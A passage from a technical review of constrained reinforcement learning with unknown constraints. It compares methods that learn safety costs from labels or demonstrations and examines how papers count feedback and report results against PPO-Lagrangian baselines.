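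Chirra and colleagues chose their segment lengths accordingly. In the Goal and Push tasks, they use one label per step because the obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly. They also use one label per step in the Driver simulator, because an untrained driver is so unsafe that every long segment would contain a violation, and labels that are all "unsafe" can't be used to distinguish one step from another. They use one label per episode in their other tasks. When they tried longer segments on the Goal task, the overestimate was considerably larger than on the circling task and performance dropped.

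Li and colleagues ran Chirra and colleagues' method on three navigation tasks and recorded both the true and the learned cost of the final policy, which gives an idea of the size of the error. Chirra and colleagues had already tested the method on two of these tasks, Goal and Push, with one label per step.

| Task | Budget | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 8.2 | 89.5 |
| Push | 35 | 20.1 | 80.5 |
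| Button | 40 | 4.3 | 78.0 |

Each step has a learned cost of 0 or 1, so on the Goal task the method must have counted at least 81 safe steps per episode as violations. The policy was well within the true budget but far outside the learned one, so the optimiser was still pushing it to be more careful. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimate to labels collected over long segments. That fits the theory, but on Goal and Push they also gave the method far fewer labels than it had originally received, and a network trained on less data would be less accurate anyway.

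An overestimate of the cost can also persist, because the policy avoids the region where the learned cost is too high and never collects the safe segments that would correct it. Where the learned cost is too low, the policy enters the region, commits violations and receives labels that raise the cost. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry partly explains why their policies became too cautious when they kept only the most recent 100,000 labelled steps, about two rounds of data. The other reason they suggest is that the classifier forgets what it learned from the discarded labels.

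They also tested a simple correction, adding a constant $\delta$ to the budget. On the circling task with a car, larger values of $\delta$ gave better results. The safety argument holds only if $\delta$ is no larger than the actual overestimate, and knowing the overestimate requires the true cost.

### Credit assignment with over-budget labels

Low and colleagues keep the product that Chirra and colleagues abandoned, but change what its factors mean. Each factor, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable after a step divided by the same probability before it. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the factor is one third and the learned cost of that step is $-\log(1/3)\approx 1.1$. A step that changes nothing costs 0. To keep the product from collapsing toward 0, they limit the logarithm of each factor to −7 or above. The checkpoints also help by shortening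 the stretches the model has to fit.

Under this scheme, the model is less likely to assign a high cost to open floor. A step in a rejected trajectory gets a low cost if similar steps are common in accepted trajectories, because the model can attribute the whole drop to another step. However, the labels don't identify the right step, since any division of the drop among the steps between two checkpoints predicts the same labels. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned costs as surrogates that are useful for control, and don't claim to recover the hidden cost of each step.

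The model also needs a memory, because whether a violation changes the label depends on how many came before it. In trajectory D, with a budget of 3, the simulator gives steps 6 to 10 the same cost, but the total passes the budget at step 9. The model therefore passes a summary of the trajectory from step to step. Low and colleagues found that their learned cost tends to peak near the point where the total passes the budget, although the true cost is the same for every violation.

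The label rule can therefore matter a good deal when researchers run one method on labels designed for another. Low and colleagues say they used the same labelling strategy, with a budget of 25, when they tested Chirra and colleagues' method. A robot might spend its first 40 steps in a hazard and then drive safely for the rest of the episode. At step 20 its total is 20, which is within the budget, so the label is "acceptable". At step 40 the total is 40, and every label from then on is "violated". If each step inherits the label of its 20-step stretch, the first 20 violations count as safe and all the safe driving after step 40 counts as unsafe. The proof that errors are always on the cautious side no longer applies, because violations now occur in segments labelled safe.

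### Counting labels

Papers report the amount of feedback in different units. Chirra and colleagues report the number of trajectories shown to the evaluator. Their algorithm determines this number as it runs, because it submits a trajectory for labelling only if it contains enough states of a kind not seen before. The averages range from 647 trajectories for the Blocked Swimmer to 7,892 for the Goal task with the simple robot. The number of labels differs far more, because each swimmer trajectory has one label and each Goal trajectory has 1,000, which makes 647 labels for the swimmer and about 7.9 million for the Goal task.

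Low and colleagues also count trajectories. They report 2,749 for HalfCheetah, but these are labelled every 20 steps, so each has 50 labels, or about 137,000 in all. When they test the method with little data, they allow it 1,000 labelled trajectories, which means up to 50,000 labels for the running robots. Their counts cover only the trajectories used to retrain the model while the policy was learning. In the main experiments, they had already trained the model on labelled data collected offline.

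Li and colleagues give every method 20,000 queries in total. Each item in their data has one comparison and two over-budget labels, and they don't specify whether a query is one of these answers or all three. At one query per step, 20,000 queries would label only 20 Goal episodes.

### How much a label can tell the learner

Even exact counts of labels would not be comparable, because some labels are easier to predict than others. The usual measure is entropy. If a yes-or-no label is "unsafe" with probability $q$, it provides on average at most

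$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information. When both answers are equally likely, this is 1 bit. When one answer is nearly certain, it is close to 0. A simulator oracle answers without randomness, so everything the learner gains from a label concerns the true constraint.

A policy that uses up a budget of 40 in an episode of 1,000 steps is in violation on 4% of them. The entropy of a step label is then

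$$H(0.04) = 0.04\times 4.64+0.96\times 0.059\approx 0.24 \text{ bits}.$$

An episode with 1,000 step labels can therefore provide at most 242 bits, and 7,892 such episodes about 1.9 million. These limits are generous. If violations come in runs of ten steps on average, an episode has about four runs and most labels repeat the one before, which lowers the limit from 0.242 to about 0.056 bits per step. Labels also add less information as the learner improves. If the classifier already predicts a label with 99% confidence, and that confidence is justified, the label adds only 0.08 bits on average.

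Under the any-violation rule, giving each of the same episodes a single label would provide almost no information. If episodes had four runs of violations on average, starting at random times, about 2% of episodes would have no violation, and the label would provide at most 0.13 bits. An over-budget label could provide close to 1 bit, because a policy near its budget exceeds it in roughly half of its episodes.

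Checkpoint labels are highly redundant. A trajectory never returns from "violated" to "acceptable", so its 50 labels are determined by the first checkpoint labeled "violated", if there is one. This gives 51 possibilities, or at most $\log_2 51\approx 5.7$ bits. The labels in Li and colleagues' data are also partly redundant. If one trajectory of a pair is within budget and the other is over, the first must have the lower cost, so the comparison adds no information. Ignoring ties, a pair has six possible combinations of labels, or at most 2.6 bits.

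| Evaluation | Labelled trajectories | Labels | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 4,113 | 4,100 bits |
| Low and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 2,749 | 137,000 | 16,000 bits |
| Li and colleagues, any control task | not stated | 20,000 queries | 20,000 to 52,000 bits |
| Chirra and colleagues, Goal | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 1.9 million bits at a 4% violation rate |

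Low and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment uses almost seven times as many labels as Li and colleagues use queries, but its labels can carry less information in total. It uses fewer labelled trajectories than Chirra and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, but its labels can carry more information in total. A claim that one method needs less feedback than another is therefore hard to interpret unless both methods received the same form of label.

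This affects a comparison in Chirra and colleagues' paper. They say they gave their two feedback-based baselines an advantage by labelling all of the roughly 10,000 trajectories, whereas their own method labelled only some. The baselines received one label per trajectory, indicating whether it was over budget. In the tasks with whole-episode segments, this is more feedback than their method received. On the Goal task, however, the baselines received at most about 10,000 bits, while their method could have received up to 1.9 million.

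Bits don't measure the work of a human evaluator either. At one second per answer, 7.9 million step labels would take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. An evaluator could instead mark where each violation begins and ends, and the script could fill in the step labels. With four violations per episode, this would take eight marks per episode, or about 63,000 for the whole experiment. The evaluator would still have to watch all 7,892 episodes.

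## Demonstrations made by agents that know the constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses demonstrations instead of labels, so the learner has to work out from the expert's route what the expert was avoiding. In its main benchmark, the expert is an agent that learned what to avoid by training on the true cost.

### Inferring a constraint from reward passed up

The usual approach assumes that the expert picks trajectories at random but favours those with high reward. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and $r(\tau)$ the total reward of a trajectory, the expert takes an allowed trajectory with probability

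$$p(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z_C},\qquad Z_C=\sum_{\tau'\text{ avoids }C} e^{r(\tau')},$$

and never takes a forbidden one. This is called the maximum-entropy model, because no other behaviour with the same average reward is more random. The learner looks for the $C$ that makes the demonstrations most likely. It already knows their rewards, so it can only raise the likelihood by shrinking $Z_C$, which means forbidding trajectories that the expert never took. Forbidding a high-reward trajectory shrinks $Z_C$ the most.

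In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid with three columns and four rows. It starts at the bottom of the left column, has to reach the bottom of the right column, and loses 1 for every move. The middle column is a stream that the robot can only cross in a straight line. Ignoring wasted moves, it has four routes, one for each row, with rewards of −2, −4, −6 and −8 from bottom to top. If the true constraint forbids crossing in rows 1 and 4, a perfect expert always crosses in row 2.

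| Rows the learner forbids | Probability of the expert's route | Gain in log-likelihood per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12 | |
| 1 | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The likelihood is highest when the learner forbids everything the expert didn't do. To keep the learner from forbidding too much, algorithms subtract a penalty for the size of the forbidden set. With a penalty of 0.5 per row for each demonstration, the learner forbids only row 1 and misses the prohibition on row 4. With a penalty of 0.1, it also forbids row 3, which is safe, and still allows row 4. The demonstrations are strong evidence about row 1 because crossing there would have saved the expert two moves, but they are almost no evidence about row 4 because the expert had no reason to cross there.

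An imperfect expert would be more informative here. An expert who behaved exactly as the formula assumes would cross in row 3 about 12% of the time, so about six of 50 demonstrations would show that row 3 is safe.

A learner could also explain the expert's detour by a penalty on the forbidden route. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give an example of why a constraint may transfer better to a new environment. The shortest path earns 10 and the next shortest 9, and the expert takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest path explains this as well as a prohibition does. But if the second path earns only 8 in a new environment, an agent that learned the penalty will take the shortest path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while an agent that learned the constraint will still avoid that path.

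### Fitting the constraint and the policy in turn

With continuous states and actions, the learner can't list forbidden cells. It trains a network $\phi(s,a)$ to estimate, between 0 and 1, whether a step is allowed, and uses $1-\phi$ as the learned cost. The product of $\phi$ over a trajectory replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the trajectory avoids $C$. For a set $D$ of $N$ demonstrations, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

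$$\sum_{\tau\in D}\sum_t\nabla\log\phi(s_t,a_t)\;-\;N\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy trained under the current learned constraint. The sum over demonstrations raises $\phi$ on steps the expert took, and the expectation lowers it on steps the learner's policy takes.

Training alternates between planning and inference, as in the survey's grid example. The algorithm trains a policy under the current learned cost, usually with PPO-Lagrangian, then uses the policy's trajectories to update $\phi$. The two terms of the gradient cancel in states that the policy and the expert visit equally often, so the loop settles when the policy matches the expert.

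The expert and the early policies share many safe states, so training pushes the classifier in both directions on those states. Liu and colleagues note in the survey that such conflicts slow training and can lead the classifier to mark safe states as unsafe. The loop also has to run policies that still break the true constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object that this is unacceptable on a real system. Their method learns a model of how the system moves from the demonstrations alone. It then uses the model to generate nearby behaviour with higher reward and treats this behaviour as examples of what the constraint forbids. They report that their method produces safer policies than existing methods that learn from a fixed dataset. Like the rest of this literature, they assume the demonstrations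 are close to optimal under the true constraint.

### How the benchmark obtains its experts

Liu and colleagues published the first common benchmark for these algorithms in 2022. They could not use people as the experts, because people's exact constraints are unknown, so they added constraints to existing simulators and trained agents to respect them. Even in the highway tasks, where the surrounding traffic is recorded, the demonstrations come from a trained agent.

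Besides the swimmer and the pendulum, the benchmark has three robots (a half-cheetah, an ant and a walker) that may not go beyond $x=-3$. They earn reward for the distance they cover, and the limit blocks running backward, which is easier for them than running forward. The benchmark also includes the two highway tasks and a 7×7 grid with four constraint maps.

The experts know the constraint because Liu and colleagues train them on the true cost, using PPO-Lagrangian or, on the grids, a similar method. They write in one sentence that the training assumes the constraints are "unknown", but this must be a slip, because the algorithm takes the true constraint function as an input. The trained expert then runs in the simulator while a script checks it against the true limit, and only trajectories without a violation enter the dataset. In effect, the script gives every episode an any-violation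 label, and the learner sees only the episodes labelled safe.

This procedure also restricts which constraints the benchmark can include. Liu and colleagues tried requiring a gap of 60 metres, which matches the advice to stay two seconds behind at the average speed in their data. Agents trained on that true cost often drove off the road to keep the gap. A 40-metre gap also worked poorly, so the benchmark uses 20 metres. Its results therefore cover only constraints that PPO-Lagrangian can satisfy when trained on the true cost.

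### Learners, measures and results

The benchmark compares four learners. MECL is the maximum-entropy method described above. BC2L trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's and uses that classifier as the constraint. GACL trains a similar classifier but adds the logarithm of its output to the reward, so a step that looks forbidden receives a very large penalty. VICRL, introduced with the benchmark, learns a probability distribution over $\phi$ for each state and action. Its policy has to satisfy constraints sampled from that distribution, which makes it more cautious where the demonstrations leave the constraint uncertain.

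The paper measures the violation rate, which is the share of trajectories that violate the true constraint, and feasible reward, which is the reward an agent collects before its first violation. Some captions instead describe feasible reward as the reward from trajectories without any violation. The results fit the first definition, since GACL violated the limit in every trajectory on the pendulum task and still has a feasible reward of 0.85.

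Each entry below gives the violation rate and then the feasible reward, averaged over five random seeds for the robots and three for driving.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% / 3,478 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,025 | 0% / 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,214 | 0% / 11,956 | 0% / 8,546 | 2% / 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100% / 0.85 | 58% / 5.7 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
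| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 142 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Highway, speed | 14% / −19 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
| Highway, gap | 19% / −17 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

VICRL does best on the half-cheetah and the ant, but no method is best in every environment. On the highway, the feasible rewards of BC2L, MECL and VICRL have standard deviations of 10 or more, so the differences between their averages mean little. GACL has the lowest violation rates there, but its car leaves the road much more often than the others do, which ends the episode and leaves less time to break a speed limit.

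On the pendulum task, VICRL had the highest average reward of the four methods, 6.6, but a cart can earn more by balancing its pole at $x\ge 0$ without going near the limit. Such a cart earns 0.1 per step, or 10 over a full episode of 100 steps.

On the grids, Liu and colleagues could compare the learned constraints with the true ones cell by cell. BC2L, MECL and VICRL mostly matched the expert's policy, but their learned constraints differed considerably from the true ones and were usually too large. MECL and VICRL both penalize the constraint's size, but this had little effect. The stream example shows how a learner can match the expert's policy with a constraint that is too large. A learner that wrongly forbids row 3 still crosses in row 2, as the expert does.

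### Demonstrations with violations and noisy dynamics

To test learning from imperfect experts, Liu and colleagues made the expert take random actions while it generated demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As that share rose, the learners' violation rates increased and their feasible rewards fell. Performance dropped most for GACL and BC2L. MECL was the most robust, though its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

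The strict maximum-entropy model would fail much sooner. In the stream example, a single demonstration that crosses in row 1 has probability zero under the true constraint, so the learner has to reject that constraint however many other demonstrations support it. The network version degrades more gradually because $\phi$ can take values between 0 and 1. A few violating steps raise $\phi$ somewhat in the forbidden region, and the policy's own visits there lower it again.

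They also added random noise to the robots' movements at every step. The learners tolerated the two lower noise levels tested but not the highest, and moderate noise even lowered the violation rates of MECL and BC2L. They attribute this drop to the methods learning stricter constraints under noise. If the expert also trained with the noise, it would have had to keep some distance from the limit, which would have the same effect.

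### What a near-optimal expert reveals

The stream example has a general version in the theory of constrained optimisation. Zhang and colleagues write the constraint as $c(x_t,u_t)\le 0$, for a state $x_t$ and an action $u_t$, and use the standard conditions for an optimal trajectory. These give each step a multiplier $\lambda_t\ge 0$, roughly the reward that the expert would gain if the limit moved slightly, with

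$$\lambda_t\,c(x_t,u_t)=0 .$$

If the expert is strictly inside the safe region, then $c<0$ and $\lambda_t$ must be zero, so that step looks the same as it would with no limit nearby. If $\lambda_t$ is positive, then $c=0$ and the expert is exactly on the boundary. At such a step, the constraint must cancel any pull from the reward towards the unsafe side, so the demonstration also gives information about which way the boundary faces. An expert that slides along a wall for 50 steps in effect provides 50 points on the wall without any labels.

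The benchmark's robots probably reveal less than this. A half-cheetah that may not run backward past $x=-3$ can run forward, and a well-trained expert presumably does so from the start. Its demonstrations lie almost entirely at positive $x$, so a limit at −1 explains them as well as one at −3. A learner that copies the expert will have a violation rate of 0% in either case. The pendulum's reward is flat to the left of −0.01, so it gives the expert no reason to move the cart towards the limit at −0.015. The only evidence for that limit comes from the random part of the model, because a cart with no limit would often drift past −0.015 and the expert's cart never does.

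*ILCL* (2025), which learns logical rules about behaviour over time, trains new policies under the learned constraint in environments the learner hasn't seen. A new environment can expose a misplaced limit because the policy can no longer succeed by retracing the expert's route. The paper uses the same strict measure, in which a single violating step makes the whole episode count as a violation, but on its own three tasks.

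Even an ideal expert's demonstrations leave some ambiguity about the constraint. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver who must not hit a tree. A safe driver must also avoid every state from which a crash is unavoidable. Control theorists call the set of these states, including the crash itself, a backward reachable tube. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert told to avoid the tree and an expert told to avoid the whole tube have the same optimal policies, so safe demonstrations cannot show which instruction the expert received. They also prove that an idealised version of the learning loop recovers the tube.

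The tube depends on the vehicle. Ignoring steering, a car moving at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. A truck that brakes half as hard needs 20. A constraint learned from the truck would forbid the car from being 15 metres from the tree at that speed, although the car could still stop. If the learned constraint were compared with the true cost at each step, it would also appear to raise false alarms just before every crash. Step labels don't have this ambiguity, because the labelling script marks the moment before an unavoidable collision as safe.

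### Cautious experts and human demonstrators

If the expert in the stream example is too cautious and always crosses in row 3, forbidding row 2 raises the log-likelihood by 2.0 per demonstration, as much as forbidding row 1. The learner then forbids row 2, the best safe route. Its policy never breaks the true constraint, so the violation rate is zero and the mistake shows only in the lower reward.

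In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded a person steering simulated robots from a keyboard in four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They gave every learner the same 40 trajectories per task, all with zero cost. The person had presumably learned what to avoid, but Papadopoulos and Vouros may also have used the true cost to filter the trajectories.

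Their own algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations, instead of learning an explicit cost function. In familiar states, the agent learns from the task reward. In unfamiliar ones, it receives a penalty, and training pushes its estimate of future reward below the estimate for a similar demonstrated state. This discourages the agent from leaving the demonstrated region to pursue a high reward, but gives it a reason to return if it leaves.

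Papadopoulos and Vouros compare SafeQIL with MECL (which they call ICRL), VICRL and SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations and ignores the task reward. They also train SAC, a standard algorithm, with no constraint. The table lists reward and then cost, averaged over three seeds. For MECL, it shows results from the better of that method's own published settings.

| Task | Human | SAC | SafeQIL | MECL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL |
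|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 23.2 / 62.6 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 |
| Circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 |
| Button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 0.3 / 222.0 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 |
| Push | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 0.0 / 203.1 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 |

They rank the methods by how much cost each removes for the reward it gives up, compared with SAC. They pick SafeQIL for Goal and Button, VICRL for Circle and SAC-GAIL for Push. No method matches the demonstrations, which had no violations, and only VICRL on Circle comes close. On Button and Push, SafeQIL's reward is negative, so it is hardly doing the task.

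The reward and the constraint conflict most in Circle, where walls cut across the rewarded path. Every demonstration has to turn away from the walls, and VICRL and SafeQIL both match the human's reward at a small fraction of SAC's cost. On Goal, where contact with hazards is brief, MECL and VICRL ended with costs of about 63. PPO, which both build on, had costs of 57 to 61 with no constraint, so whatever they inferred had no visible benefit.

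The human earned less than half of SAC's reward on Goal. Part of that gap comes from avoiding hazards, and part is probably because a person at a keyboard is slower than a trained agent. An algorithm that assumes a near-optimal expert attributes the whole gap to the constraint. On Push, the human earned five times as much as SAC, which causes a different problem. The inference relies on the learner's policy going where the reward is, so that its departures from the expert's route are evidence of a constraint. If the policy departs from the route because it can't do the task, the learner may mark those places as unsafe too.

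Papadopoulos and Vouros also repeated the Goal and Push experiments with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations and report that performance generally got worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that similar situations led to different actions. The results are more mixed than their summary suggests. On Goal, SafeQIL earned a reward of 11.3 at a cost of 34.1 with 160 demonstrations, which is twice its reward with 40 demonstrations at the same cost. Their conclusion also rests partly on a worst-case score that penalises variation between seeds, which is hard to estimate from only three seeds. If drift is the cause, tests with trained expert agents will usually not reveal it, because a single fixed policy produces all the demonstrations.

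## Comparing learners with methods that are given the cost or the budget

A learner's return and true cost are hard to judge on their own, so researchers also train methods that are given more information about the constraint. The amount of extra information varies from paper to paper because the learners start with different information. The learners include RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback) by Chirra and colleagues, TraCeS by Low and colleagues, and PbCRL (preference-based constrained reinforcement learning) by Li and colleagues. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2024) write the constraint as a logical formula, so the learner has to find only the numbers in it.

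The baseline SIM imitates good trajectories and avoids bad ones. Chirra and colleagues run it both with the true cost and with feedback alone. Li and colleagues use the baseline PPO-BT, which learns a cost from the same kinds of label as PbCRL, but with the plain Bradley–Terry model.

| Method | Cost function | Budget | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | given | given | none |
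| SIM with known costs | given | given | none |
| SIM from feedback | hidden | applied in the labels | over-budget labels |
| RLSF | hidden | given | safe or unsafe labels for segments |
| Yifru and Baheri's learner | template given, numbers hidden | implied by the template | safe or unsafe labels for trajectories |
| TraCeS | hidden | hidden | over-budget labels, and the share of trajectories that must be acceptable |
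| PbCRL and PPO-BT | hidden | hidden | comparisons and over-budget labels |

The table covers only what the papers declare, and a learner may get more than that.

A formula template gives the learner much of the constraint in advance. Suppose the template is "the distance to the hazard is always greater than $c$", with only $c$ unknown. Each trajectory then reduces to one number, the robot's smallest distance from the hazard. If that distance is 0.35 metres in a safe trajectory and 0.28 in an unsafe one, $c$ lies between those values, and labelling a trajectory with a smallest distance of 0.315 would halve the range. The word "always" also sets the budget to zero, because it allows no violations. RLSF, by contrast, has to learn from its labels that distance to hazards matters.

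Yifru and Baheri start with a small set of safe and unsafe trajectories and a constraint formula with missing numbers. They search for the numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the candidates tried so far and picks the next one by its expected improvement. They train a policy under the resulting formula, a human expert labels the policy's trajectories, and the cycle repeats. They report that the method performs about as well as an ideal case in which the constraint is fully known in advance. Since the learner was given the form of the constraint, the result mainly shows that it can find the numbers.

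### Reported returns and costs

Each entry below gives the return and then the true cost. The RLSF rows show PPO-Lagrangian's best seed, and all other entries are averages.

| Learner | Task | Budget | PPO-Lagrangian | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | Goal, point robot | 40 | 26.16 / 34.19 | 24.65 / 35.08 |
| RLSF | Goal, car | 40 | 27.37 / 41.67 | 24.28 / 41.25 |
| RLSF | Push, point robot | 35 | 6.00 / 26.08 | 2.68 / 30.51 |
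| RLSF | Push, car | 35 | 3.07 / 20.53 | 1.54 / 27.69 |
| PbCRL | Goal | 20 | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 |
| PbCRL | Push | 35 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 |
| PbCRL | Button | 40 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 |
| PbCRL | HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,367 / 4.66 |
| PbCRL | Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,659 / 4.62 |
| PbCRL | Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,247 / 4.85 |
| TraCeS | Circle, point robot | 25 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
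| TraCeS | HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| TraCeS | Hopper | 25 | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| TraCeS | Drone Run | 25 | 459 / 33.2 | 440 / 13.6 |

On the Goal task with the point robot, RLSF earned 94% of the reference's return at nearly the same cost. On the two Push tasks, it earned half or less. Chirra and colleagues say that RLSF comes within about 80% of PPO-Lagrangian in seven of eleven tasks. Those seven must include HalfCheetah, where RLSF earned 76% of the reference's return.

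PbCRL stayed within budget on all six tasks and earned at least 87% of the reference's return on every task except Push, where it earned 67%. Li and colleagues say that it outperforms the other learners. Its closest rival, PPO-BT, went over budget on five tasks but beat PbCRL on the sixth, Walker2d (a two-legged runner), where it earned 2,807 at a cost of 4.91 and satisfied the constraint.

The TraCeS figures come from an earlier version of Low and colleagues' paper, in which the learner stayed within the budget of 25 on all twelve tasks. Its return was 79% to 99% of the reference's on eleven tasks and 154% on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The version published in 2026 also covers twelve tasks and describes TraCeS as competitive with methods that are given the cost, the budget or both.

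A cost close to the budget is weak evidence of success, because a method can incur more violations without getting more reward. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 25, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of about 2 and a reward of 3,008, while TraCeS had a cost of 22 and a reward of 2,373.

### Best seeds and averages

Chirra and colleagues ran each method with six random seeds. They report the average for RLSF but only the best seed for PPO-Lagrangian and SIM with known costs, explaining that they aim to match those two methods, not beat them. This makes the gap between RLSF and those methods look larger than it is.

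A rough correction is possible. If returns vary between seeds like a normal distribution, the best of six lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. RLSF's average on the point robot's Goal task has a standard error of 0.59, which corresponds to a standard deviation of $0.59\times\sqrt{6}\approx 1.45$. Its best seed would then be expected at about

$$24.65 + 1.27\times 1.45 \approx 26.5,$$

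slightly above PPO-Lagrangian's 26.16. On Push with the point robot, the same correction raises RLSF from 2.68 to about 5.9, against 6.00 for the reference. The apparent loss of more than half the return could be almost entirely a matter of reporting.

The correction doesn't account for cost, and a seed with a high return may also have a high cost. Chirra and colleagues don't define "best" either. PPO-Lagrangian's best run with the car on Goal had a cost of 41.67, which is over the budget of 40, so either no seed stayed within the budget or a run didn't have to stay within it to count as best.

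Reporting the reference's best seed is the cautious choice when claiming that RLSF comes close to the reference, but it exaggerates how much knowing the true cost helps and hides how often the reference fails. Low and colleagues report averages over eight seeds for every method. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian's cost averages 29.1 with a standard deviation of 36.2, so some seeds went far over budget, which a table of best seeds would probably not have shown.

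The two papers also report spread differently, with Chirra and colleagues giving standard errors and Low and colleagues giving standard deviations. RLSF's cost of 35.08 ± 1.08 on Goal corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6, so comparing the two papers' figures directly makes RLSF look more consistent than it is.

### Why PPO-Lagrangian is not an upper bound

Chirra and colleagues and Li and colleagues both call PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost an upper bound. An upper bound does exist. Let $J^*$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve within the budget. No learner that satisfies the constraint can beat $J^*$. But PPO-Lagrangian doesn't compute $J^*$. It produces one trained policy $\pi_L$, and if that policy satisfies the constraint, then

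$$J_r(\pi_L)\le J^* .$$

The reference's return is therefore a lower bound on the highest return achievable within the budget, which would be the upper bound for the comparison. If $\pi_L$ exceeds the budget, its return is neither a lower nor an upper bound on that maximum.

PPO-Lagrangian often exceeds the budget. In Li and colleagues' main results, it did so on three of six tasks, though only slightly (on Goal, for example, its cost was 20.70 against a budget of 20). In Low and colleagues' results, it did so on five of twelve, including Drone Run, where its cost was 33.2 against a budget of 25. In Chirra and colleagues' results, its best seed on the Blocked Swimmer violated the constraint on 3.9% of steps, or about 39 per episode, although the budget was zero. RLSF's rate there was 0.01%, so part of PPO-Lagrangian's higher return may have come from breaking the limit.

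Other methods that are given the cost can also do much better than PPO-Lagrangian. On the Biased Pendulum, an episode has at most 1,000 steps, each worth at most 1, so the return cannot exceed 1,000. SIM with known costs earned 983 with violations on 0.1% of steps, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 717. A learner that matched PPO-Lagrangian's "upper bound" on this task would still earn over a quarter less than SIM. On Push with the point robot, SIM earned 10.84 and PPO-Lagrangian 6.00, at nearly the same cost.

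Learners sometimes beat the reference too. In Low and colleagues' experiments on Hopper, TraCeS and RLSF earned 1,611 and 1,578 at costs of 17.1 and 20.4, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 1,046 at a cost of 29.1. On Walker2d, RLSF earned more than the reference, and its cost was 0.3 compared with the reference's 10.3. A learned cost can't contain more information about the true constraint than the true cost does, so the advantage must come from training. Some of PPO-Lagrangian's seeds may have failed, or the learned cost may have been easier to optimise.

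A better reference would be the highest return within budget from several algorithms trained on the true cost. That is still a lower bound on $J^*$, but a tighter one.

### One algorithm with and without the true cost

Comparing a learner with a different algorithm mixes two effects. Write $J(A,\text{true})$ for the return of algorithm $A$ with the true cost and $J(A,\text{fb})$ for its return with feedback only. With P for PPO-Lagrangian and S for SIM, the gap between them is

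$$J(P,\text{true})-J(S,\text{fb})=\big[J(P,\text{true})-J(S,\text{true})\big]+\big[J(S,\text{true})-J(S,\text{fb})\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference between two algorithms with the same information, and the second is the value of the information to one algorithm. On the Biased Pendulum, SIM earned 577 from feedback, so the numbers are

$$717-577=(717-983)+(983-577),\qquad 140=-266+406 .$$

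The benefit of having the true cost seems to be 140 when SIM without it is compared with PPO-Lagrangian, but it is 406 when SIM is compared with and without the true cost. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian misses most of the benefit because SIM is the better algorithm on this task. Running the same algorithm both ways is therefore more informative.

Chirra and colleagues' results for SIM don't show how much knowing the true cost helps, because the known-cost figure is for the best seed and the feedback figure is an average. SIM from feedback had an average violation rate of 48.6% on the pendulum, with a standard error of 21.7 over six seeds. That spread is nearly the maximum possible for rates between 0% and 100%, which implies that about three seeds violated the constraint on almost every step and the other three hardly ever did. The best seed trained from feedback may therefore have been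 close to the best seed trained on the true cost, with the difference being how often training succeeds.

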